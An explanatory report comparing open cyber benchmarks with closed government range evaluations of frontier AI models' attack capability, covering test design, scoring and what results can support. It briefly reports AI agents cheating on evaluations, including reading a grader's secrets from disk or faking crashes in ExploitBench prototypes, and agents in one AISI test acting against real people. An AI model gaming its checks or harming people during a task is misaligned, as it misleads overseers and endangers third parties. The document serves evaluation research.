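# Can open-source test environments replace closed government cyber evaluations of frontier AI models?

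## What a cyber evaluation consists of, and what verifying a claim requires

A cyber evaluation tests how much of a computer attack an AI model can carry out when directed to. Evaluators set up a target, connect the model to it, let the model work within fixed limits and record how far it gets. AI developers, universities, other private firms and, since 2023, governments run these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time.

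The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation in the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after their release and says its funding is £66 million a year. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The US government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits an executive order, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says has agencies write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Most of the centre's evaluations carry the older name.

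Governments test models for attack skill because they consider it a matter of national security and because it has grown quickly. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity with biological and chemical weapons among the risks that the centre must evaluate. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2023 models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Defenders can also use test results to estimate how long they have to prepare before models that anyone can download match the current abilities of the best private ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the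 Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put that lag at 4 to 7 months.

Much of this testing is closed, meaning the evaluator withholds the tasks, the target systems or the solutions from the public. AISI, for example, withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Universities and others have published open environments, whose tasks, target systems and scoring code anyone can run. Whether open tests could replace closed ones depends on what a test contains and what people want to conclude from it.

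### Three kinds of test

The shortest kind of test is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), an exercise from security competitions. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that the model connects to a vulnerable server that holds a hidden string, the flag, and scores if it returns that string. The target could be a web server with one deliberate flaw and a flag in its database. AISI has a suite of 96 such tasks at four levels of difficulty, from "technical non-expert" to "expert", where a human would typically need ten years' experience.

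In an exploit-development benchmark, the model receives a known flaw in real software and must build a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of the machine. *ExploitBench* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines in which an attacker must chain many steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four segments. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The range contains a planted attack path, which is a route to the goal that the designers built in. Ghanem explains that AISI moved towards ranges because the target in a CTF is at most a handful of machines that can all see one another, usually with one operating system and few false leads. In a larger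 network, the model has to explore, backtrack, and apply in one place what it learned in another. Much of that work is dull, so competition organisers have little reason to include it, but it could slow down a real attacker.

### The parts of an evaluation

All three kinds of test have the same working parts:

- the environment, meaning the target systems and the task to do there
- the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act
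- the token budget, the amount of text that the model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or a piece of one)
- the model version, with or without its safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitors that stop a deployed model from helping with attacks
- the verifier, the program that decides whether an attempt succeeded
- the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did during each attempt
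- the reported score, usually an average over tasks and repeated attempts

A score reflects all of these at once. AISI's engineers spent two weeks improving the scaffold around a single model and raised its success rate on a set of practice tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Work to get the best performance out of a model is called elicitation. The best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. In the *ExploitBench* experiments, a change in the surrounding software moved different models' results by different amounts, which suggests that a poor scaffold can also distort comparisons between models.

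The result also depends on the token budget. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones with 100 million tokens per attempt. Its performance was still improving at that limit, and AISI expects that it would have completed more steps with a larger budget. A reader therefore needs to know the budget to compare the 22-step average with other results.

Verifiers can be very simple. In a CTF, the program only checks whether two strings match, which makes grading easy but gives no credit for partial progress. A match also doesn't show how the model obtained the flag. In its engineering guidance on evaluations, Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations interviewed by the Associated Press,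 points out that an agent may also make a serious mistake on the way to a correct booking.

AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. NIST advises evaluators to review transcripts for cheating, close loopholes in the tasks and state clear rules in the prompt. Someone who sees only the score cannot check the transcripts, tasks or prompts.

### Openness, part by part

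An evaluator can publish some of these parts and withhold others. For example, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports one public test, ExploitBench, and one closed test, The Last Ones. The token budget, average number of steps and number of complete runs for the Last Ones range are public, but the assessment contains no transcripts. For comparison, the evaluators ran leading American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, whereas the versions on public sale have them on.

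AISI withholds its high-risk tasks but has released Inspect Cyber, an open-source version of its framework for building and running cyber evaluations. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges, includes published tools for deployment, execution, transcript collection and verification, so anyone who runs it can produce their own complete record.

Results can also stay closed. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with a limited group that includes government agencies. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the American centre had stopped publishing its research, but this seems too strong, since NIST lists an item from the centre on GLM-5.3, a model of August 2026, and guidance on handling incidents. The rules for testing may be secret too. The White House finalised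 a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). A month later it had still not released the text, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

Publishing an environment, unlike publishing only a score, can expose later models to the tasks and solutions through their training data. This exposure is called contamination, and it inflates scores. NIST distinguishes it from a related problem, in which an agent with internet access looks up the solution during the test. Evaluators who want to avoid contamination use held-out tasks, which they keep private so that no developer can train on them.

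The word "open" means something different when applied to models. An open-weight model is one whose weights (the parameters, or numbers, produced by training) anyone can download, run and modify. A publicly available model is one that the public can use in some form, often only through the developer's own servers. When AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July 2026, Kimi K3 had been publicly available for a week, but Moonshot AI had not yet released its weights. The way the company hosted the model limited which tests the two institutes could run. Both properties are independent of whether a test is open. The institutes ran the closed-weight American models on the open ExploitBench, and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the closed range.

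An outsider gains more from an open environment when the model is open-weight, because they can then get every part of the evaluation. AISI notes that refusal training is often easy to reverse once the weights are public, and filters that run on a developer's servers no longer apply. If the model is closed-weight, the developer decides which version to supply, and the public version may refuse to attempt the task.

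### Three kinds of claim

People use cyber evaluations to support claims about how models rank against each other, how fast progress is, and what level of capability a model has reached. Each kind of claim needs different evidence.

A claim about order is a claim that one model is stronger than another. For example, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models step 28.5. To support such a ranking, a test must treat the models alike and be neither so easy that they all pass nor so hard that they all fail. It need not closely resemble a real attack, as long as it requires the relevant skills.

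Verifying a claim about how fast capabilities are improving requires repeated measurements on the same scale. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, estimated that the length of cyber task that models can complete was doubling roughly every eight months, and treated that figure as an upper bound on the doubling time. The estimate is now dated, because AISI counts two models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, among the largest jumps it has seen since it began testing. To compare new models with old ones, AISI sometimes uses a subset of 70 of its 96 short tasks, because a trend is hard to interpret if the tasks change.

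CAISI handles changing tasks by combining results from several benchmarks into one scale. Its method is similar to item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. On CAISI's scale, a lead of *d* points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(*d*/400). If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points above it would solve the task about 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1). Kimi K3's place on the scale is less certain than the other models' because CAISI had to estimate it from ExploitBench alone.

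A claim about level is that a model can or cannot do a stated thing. Capability verification, in the strict sense, means checking such a claim independently of whoever makes it, and it depends heavily on how closely the test resembles the real world. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once it had access to the network. AISI did not extend this conclusion to well-defended systems, because its ranges have no active defenders and do not penalize the model for setting off alerts.

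It is also harder to show that a model cannot do something than to show that it can. One honest success, recorded in a transcript, is enough to show that a model can do something under the conditions of the test, but a failure has many possible causes. Mythos Preview did not complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's range for industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so the result reveals little about its skill with industrial equipment. A failure can also be due to chance. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten on average will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, and with slightly worse luck the evaluators would have recorded no success. To argue convincingly that a model cannot do something, an evaluator therefore needs many attempts, a large token budget, serious elicitation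 and a version of the model without safeguards.

### When an open test stands in for a closed one

An open test can replace a closed one for a given claim if it would lead a careful reader to the same conclusion. A careful reader considers the scaffold, budget, safeguards and number of attempts, and is less confident when information about any of them is missing. If the open test would leave this reader undecided where the closed test would have allowed a conclusion, it is not a replacement. The two scores need not match, and usually could not, because a percentage of exploits and a count of steps measure different things.

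The definition uses the closed result as the point of comparison, but that result may be wrong. A closed test may contain a faulty task or a loophole that outsiders cannot find, so when the two tests disagree, the open one may be right. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from January 2026, names validity, transparency and reproducibility as the qualities that good practice should support. Publishing a test directly helps with transparency and reproducibility, but it does not ensure that the test is valid, meaning that it measures what the claim is about.

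The Kimi K3 assessment shows why the answer has to be given claim by claim. Both the public benchmark, ExploitBench, and the closed range ranked Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 and well below the leading American models. But in ExploitBench's 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never reached the top rung, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best models reached it in 20 on average. A reader with only that result might well doubt that the model could complete an attack, yet it did so once on the closed range, against a network without defenders. The two findings are compatible because building an exploit for a modern browser and working through a weak corporate network are different skills. For this model, then, ExploitBench could replace the range for ranking it against other models, but not for establishing how capable it was. Even the agreement on ranking depended on access, since the institutes that ran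 both tests had American models without safeguards. Someone with the same public tasks but only the public versions of those models might have measured refusals instead of skill.

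## How closed government evaluations work

A closed government evaluation begins when a developer gives the evaluator access to a model, often before the public can use it. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, shortly before its release, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. According to Ghanem, AISI committed early to automated tests, which a program can grade, partly because the access windows are short.

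AISI tested a version of the model with its cyber safeguards switched off. Switching them off matters more as safeguards improve. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.2 Astra, refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which try to get a model to help despite its refusal training. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. If an evaluator left the safeguards on, the more capable model could easily get the lower score. With them off, the score measures what the model can do, but it is little guide to how much help a customer could get from the version on sale.

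Evaluators can also lose access for political reasons. In September 2026, President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American labs had done their own testing, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. By 12 October AISI was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. AISI had also chosen to pause its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of its tests took action against real people. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI says it restarted most of its evaluation work around 1 October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs its tests.

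### The narrow tasks

In 2023, most evaluations of this kind consisted of graded questions and answers, but Ghanem says that AISI used capture-the-flag tasks from the start for its suite of short tasks, adapting some from public security competitions and commissioning others. AISI can estimate the difficulty of a public task from the competition's records, because hundreds of people may have attempted it and the organisers recorded their times. However, competitors usually publish the solution online. A commissioned task has no published solution and can match the risks that AISI wants to study, but AISI has to find people to attempt it before it knows how hard the task is.

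For recent models, AISI averages five attempts per task. It allows up to 2.5 million tokens at the two lower difficulty levels (technical non-expert and apprentice) and up to 50 million at the two upper levels (practitioner and expert).

AISI also uses the suite to estimate how fast models are improving. It measures each task's length by the time a human expert would need. AISI reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's success rates to calculate its time horizon, the length of task the model would complete 80% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

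In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow nearly threefold at the earlier rate and nearly sixfold at the newer one. Leaving out any single model keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

The suite is much weaker on long tasks. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has timed few people on any of the six. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Both did so under the cap of 2.5 million tokens, which AISI keeps low so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon, even though keeping the tasks private protects them from contamination.

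Some of the testing produces impressions rather than scores. In early 2025, Ghanem described sessions in which a specialist gives a model a hard task and offers hints between its actions to see how much help it needs. In other sessions, the specialist plays an unsophisticated attacker and asks the model how to achieve some harmful effect. AISI considers these impressions worth having because a new model may be good at something that no existing test covers.

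### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Besides narrow tasks, the evaluations use ranges, which are simulated networks. In the range called The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a corporate network and must reach a protected internal database and take data from it. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the 32 steps fall into 9 milestones. The model works through a simple agent scaffold with the tools in Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing. Because a long attempt produces more text than a model can process at once, the software condenses the earlier text as it goes.

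AISI knows every step of the planted attack path in advance, so it can easily measure how far a model gets. In its April evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped at step 16 on average and Mythos Preview at step 22. The planted path also makes the range easier than a real network, because the model can rely on there being a way through.

In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 in April. The difference could be luck. If two equally strong versions made 10 attempts each and completed the range nine times in total, one would lead by three or more about 37% of the time. GPT-5.5, the second model to complete the range, did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

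AISI had better evidence of the newer version's strength from Cooling Tower, its industrial range. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version never did. Both versions are called Mythos Preview, so a reader comparing results needs to know the checkpoint as well as the model. AISI similarly concluded that its estimate of what the best models can do may change without any new release.

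### Zero Energy

In April, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the strongest models. It spent the next months building harder ranges, and on 1 December 2026 it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted attack path.

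The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design. The NCSC found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies on another outlet's summary. Engadget reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

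The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* gives the fullest account of the range's design. The company has three separate Windows domains or groups of domains, for corporate work, management and research. Staff use single sign-on, administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and automated protection runs on the machines. The model starts on a Kali Linux machine that can reach the network, but it has no login credentials for the company's systems. Its goal is to take control of the research domain, which it proves by submitting the main administrator account's password hash (the scrambled form in which a system stores a password). AISI tells the model this goal but gives no hints.

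The tests ran without internet access, and AISI separately monitored the models' actions to keep them within bounds, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

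An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Half of its 12 runs took at least 15.4 hours, so AISI must have run several at once to finish in four days of testing.

Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence that the model is reliable under these conditions. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed all twelve times only about 5% of the time. Help Net Security quotes AISI's technical report on how the models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

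In the table, both Astra models clearly rank above GPT-5.6 Sol. The table is less useful for comparing the two Astra models, because both solved the range every time and differed only in speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast and cost about 60% less. Nobody can calculate a rate of progress from The Last Ones to Zero Energy, because the two ranges share no scale. AISI calls the result evidence of "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026", which is reasonable as a statement of direction. But a count of solved runs doesn't show how close the failed runs came, so a modest improvement in skill could have turned a model that always failed into one that always succeeded.

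### What Zero Energy leaves open

The claim about capability level is that these models can take over a hardened company network without human help. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", which OpenAI defines partly as the ability to carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. How well the results apply to real companies depends on how the range differed from a real network, and AISI listed many differences.

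Several differences from a real company's network made the attack easier. Nobody watched the network or responded to alerts, although automated protection was running. AISI turned off a group of Windows security features, including Credential Guard, which protects stored login details, because they did not work well on the virtual machines. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services for logins and security. It had no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in a real company. The absence of old systems may have made the attack harder, since they are often the weakest.

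The most awkward caveat is that AISI misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal services directly from their starting machine, without first breaking into the company's outward-facing systems. The models still had no login credentials. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's description of this as a position of "assumed compromise", meaning the test began as if an attacker had already got inside. Diario TI reports that AISI's own review missed the error.

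Because of the error, the Astra runs show only that the models could get from inside a hardened network to control of its research systems, not that they could have broken in from outside, which was part of what AISI had wanted to test. The Last Ones, the older range, also begins after an attacker has gained access, so the error mainly removed one of Zero Energy's intended advances over it. The description of Zero Energy as a range without a planted path also needs qualifying, because part of the way in existed by accident, even though AISI planted nothing. The ranking of the models should still hold as long as GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage.

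AISI will fix the error and strengthen the isolation between parts of the network. It also plans to test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, so it can measure the break-in separately from what the model does afterward.

Other conditions probably held the models back. Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human steering the agent could all have improved the results, and AISI regards its findings as a minimum estimate of what the models can do. AISI tested the models working alone and did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

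Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. According to Help Net Security, he told British organisations that it was possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some of the country's company networks on their own. The evidence supports this claim better than the stronger claim that the models can defeat good security in general.

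### What AISI publishes and what it withholds

AISI's recent posts describe its evaluations in considerable detail. The April evaluation of Mythos Preview includes average success rates at each difficulty level, the number of attempts, the token budgets, and a chart of steps completed against tokens spent, with the best and worst runs marked. A separate paper describes the ranges. For Zero Energy, AISI published a technical report on the design, starting position, costs and faults.

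The ranges, the solutions and the high-risk tasks stay private. In some publications, AISI reports on only part of its suite. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for instance, uses subsets that AISI considers representative.

AISI has also tested many more models than it has written about. By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, but in January 2026 Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted only two detailed evaluations of named models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI has named models more often since April, but it still chooses which results to publish, so readers cannot tell whether the unpublished results were less striking than the published ones.

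A reader can therefore check whether AISI's conclusions follow from the conditions it describes, but not whether it describes those conditions accurately. Outsiders know about the router error only because AISI disclosed it. Before AISI found the error, its own staff would have unknowingly described the starting position wrongly. The NCSC's review could not guarantee a correct setup either, because one machine can be misconfigured even when the design is sound. If the range had been published, anyone could have inspected the router's settings, although it is far from certain that anyone would have.

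### Secrecy, access and expertise

Keeping the tasks secret is only one of the things that make AISI's results informative, and people easily give it credit for what the others contribute. Secrecy mainly rules out the possibility that a model scored well because it had seen the task in training. Zero Energy was new when the Astra models attempted it, so they can hardly have learned its layout or a solution from their training data. AISI only needed to keep the range private until those runs were over. It has to keep it private for longer if it wants to test later models on it, or if it believes the range would help attackers.

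Access to the model is separate from access to the test. If AISI had published Zero Energy on the day of the test, a university could have built a copy and afforded the runs, since twelve at the median cost come to about $2,000. But with only the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, it would probably have spent much of its time measuring refusals. Access to the model is just as valuable when the test is public, as with ExploitBench. A government could keep its arrangements with developers and still publish every task it uses.

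Expert staff matter most before a run starts. Ghanem thinks good ranges are rare largely because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. Many existing ranges are designed to train human defenders and tend to lead the trainee towards one weakness. Others are assembled automatically by software from stock parts. He doubts such software can reproduce the connections found in a real network, such as a document on one machine that reveals how a distant part of the system works.

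The engineering is demanding too. AISI chose to build its ranges from complete virtual machines nested inside powerful physical servers, because containers, the lightweight packages in which most short tasks run, cannot easily host Windows or realistic monitoring. One drawback is that AISI had to turn off Credential Guard in Zero Energy, and it gave the nested virtual machines as the reason. This expertise does not depend on secrecy. If AISI published a finished range, others could use it without repeating the work, though they would still need suitable servers and people able to interpret the results.

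### Whether it takes a government

Private companies already do much of the work in these evaluations, which suggests that a government need not run them. SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy, and in May 2026 AISI announced a collaboration with Microsoft on evaluating high-risk capabilities. Developers can give an unreleased model to a private evaluator as easily as to a government one, and the White House's intervention in September showed that a government institute can lose access for reasons unrelated to its competence.

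Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models' attack skills, ran its own three test suites on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. One of them, FrontierCyber, tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. On CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack and recover from setbacks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% and GPT-5.6 Sol 27%. GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once.

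Irregular's results agree with Zero Energy's that GPT-6 Astra is the stronger model. They also measure the gap between the models and leave room for later models to score higher. Zero Energy reveals little about the size of the gap, because GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt and the other model on none. Both models did better on Irregular's Hard challenges than on its Medium ones, so either the labels are a poor guide to what models find difficult, or the groups are too small for the difference to mean much.

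So a private company can test a frontier model on demanding tasks and reach a conclusion that a government would recognise. It would find it harder to judge what the result means for real networks. Haigh's estimate that the newest models could compromise some British networks relied on the NCSC's knowledge of the security practices it commonly encounters in them. A private security firm knows its own customers' networks, but the NCSC is better placed to judge how a simulated company compares with real British companies.

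## What open environments contain and how they score

Most open cyber tests consist of short exercises or single flaws in real software. Universities had far fewer options for testing a model on a whole network, because ranges like The Last Ones were private. In June 2026 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai released *AgentCyberRange* to fill this gap. The group put the target systems and testing code on GitHub and the full dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

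### What AgentCyberRange contains

The first part has 15 real web applications, such as WordPress, with 110 flaws of 17 types. Of these, 56 were already public, 18 were undisclosed, and the designers added 36. They put the added flaws behind ordinary features, so a model has to explore the application before it can attack, for example by logging in and finding a particular administration page.

The second part has eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. A typical network has about 20 machines across three to seven subnetworks. Only three to six machines lie on the planted attack path, and the rest are decoys or supporting services. The model has to break into an entry machine and use it to reach others it cannot reach from outside. The paper calls this part "post-exploitation", which normally means what an attacker does after the first break-in. Here, however, the first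 break-in is part of the task, unlike in The Last Ones.

Each task comes in three versions with different amounts of help. For a web application, the model receives only the address, the address and a list of the pages with flaws, or both plus the type of each flaw. For a network, it receives only the entry points, the entry points and a map, or both plus details of specific weaknesses. Comparing the versions helps show why a model fails. If it does much better once it knows where the flaws are, its main difficulty was finding them.

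### From prompt to verdict

An attempt starts with an adapter, a small program that turns the task and its limits into a command for a particular agent. GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code, both commercial coding agents. Models without an agent of their own ran in Claude Code. The scores therefore rank combinations of a model and an agent.

The toolchain then starts the agent in its own container with common security tools. The toolchain also builds a fresh copy of the target, waits until it is ready and exposes only the entry points. All traffic between the agent and the model passes through a recorder, which saves the inputs, responses, tool calls, token counts and errors in the same format for every agent. The attempt ends when the agent stops, reaches the step limit (150 for a web application, 500 for a network) or has run for two hours. The toolchain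 then cleans up the target so the next attempt starts afresh.

For a web application, the agent must submit a program that demonstrates the flaw. If the flaw lets an outsider read the application's database, for example, the program must retrieve a random string that the evaluators placed there. A model cannot guess the string or remember it from training. However, an application may have several flaws of the same type, and the string does not show which one the agent used. The verifier therefore also compares the address the agent attacked with the address in a reference solution.

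On the networks, the agent must leave a marker file in a specified place on each machine it takes over. The verifier checks those places at intervals. If the task requires administrator rights, the file must go in a folder that only an administrator can write to. A marker proves only that the agent could write a file there, which usually but not always means it controlled the machine. An agent could also place a marker through the container software without attacking anything. The prompt forbids this, and a reader with the transcripts can check for it.

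The web verifier gives no credit for real flaws that are missing from its list. The agents found several such flaws, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular tool for building AI image workflows. The designers had to confirm these finds by hand and left them out of the scores.

### Reading the AgentCyberRange scores

The table gives success rates averaged over three attempts. "Full hints" is the version with the most help.

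| Model | Web, no hints | Web, full hints | Networks, no hints | Networks, full hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 33.0% | 31.7% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6% | 23.9% | 15.0% | 30.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 20.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2% | 20.6% | 12.2% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 14.9% | 11.4% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.0% | 10.0% | 5.7% | 13.0% |

The web percentages are shares of the 110 flaws. The network percentages are harder to interpret because the paper does not state their total. The single-attempt rates all fit a total of 41. For example, GPT-5.5's 31.71% is 13 out of 41, and GLM-5.1's 17.07% is 7 out of 41. But the paper lists 43 machines on the attack paths and does not explain the difference. A note beside the detailed results describes the rates as averages over the eight ranges. That does not fit either, because the ranges have different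 numbers of scored machines, and averaging their separate rates would not keep producing exact multiples of 1/41.

If the total were 43, GPT-5.5's score would fall only to 30.2%, and the ranking would stay the same. Readers are more likely to mistakenly apply the percentage to all 156 machines, including the 113 decoys that do not count towards the score. GPT-5.5 took over about 13 machines in an attempt at all eight networks, or between one and two per network.

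How attempts are combined matters more than the missing machines. GPT-5.5 exploited 16.1% of the web flaws in an average attempt, but 28.2% of them at least once in three attempts. The first figure better predicts the result of a single attempt, and the second better indicates what the model can do at all.

Different hints helped GPT-5.5 in the two parts. On the web tasks, its main problem was finding the right page. Telling it which pages had flaws doubled its score to 32.1%, and telling it the type of flaw added almost nothing. On the networks, a map raised its score by less than one percentage point, while details of specific weaknesses raised it to 46.3%.

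### Scoring an exploit by milestones

*ExploitBench*, the Carnegie Mellon test, has no network to explore. It measures in more detail how far a model gets with a single flaw. For each of the 41 flaws in V8, the model receives the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed the flaw. The patch shows where the problem was, but the model has no example of an exploit. The benchmark has 16 milestones in five tiers:

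1. The model's program reaches the flawed code.
2. It triggers the flaw, so that the vulnerable version of V8 misbehaves and the patched version does not.
3. It gains controlled access to memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier that is meant to contain the damage.
4. It gets past the sandbox to the rest of the process's memory.
5. It takes control of the process and, at the final milestone, runs code of the attacker's choice.

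The grader uses its own copies of V8, so changes the model makes to its working copy don't affect the result. To check memory access, the grader creates new random secrets for every submission, and the program has to find them. The program must pass three rounds with different secrets, which rules out lucky guesses and answers copied from an earlier run. No language model judges the results. In early prototypes, models could cheat by reading the grader's secrets from the disk or faking a crash, but the designers closed both loopholes.

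The next table gives results from May 2026 for five of the nine models. It counts the flaws on which each model reached a tier at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Memory inside sandbox | Memory outside sandbox | Ran own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
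| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the benchmark had counted only complete exploits, every model except Mythos Preview would have scored zero, leaving no way to rank them. If it had counted only triggered flaws, Mythos Preview would have scored 90% and seemed close to the limit of what the test could measure, even though it completed exploits for fewer than half of the flaws. The ranking can also depend on which milestone is counted. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead of GPT-5.5 inside the sandbox but behind it elsewhere.

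ExploitBench limits each attempt to 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. It has no time limit because some developers' servers respond more slowly than others. It cites *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark with a two-hour limit, in which some models took about eight times as many turns as others. AgentCyberRange has a two-hour limit as well as its step limits. GPT-5.5's attempts on the networks averaged 85 minutes and GLM-5.1's averaged 111, so GLM-5.1 must often have run out of time or come close. Part of GPT-5.5's lead could therefore reflect faster servers.

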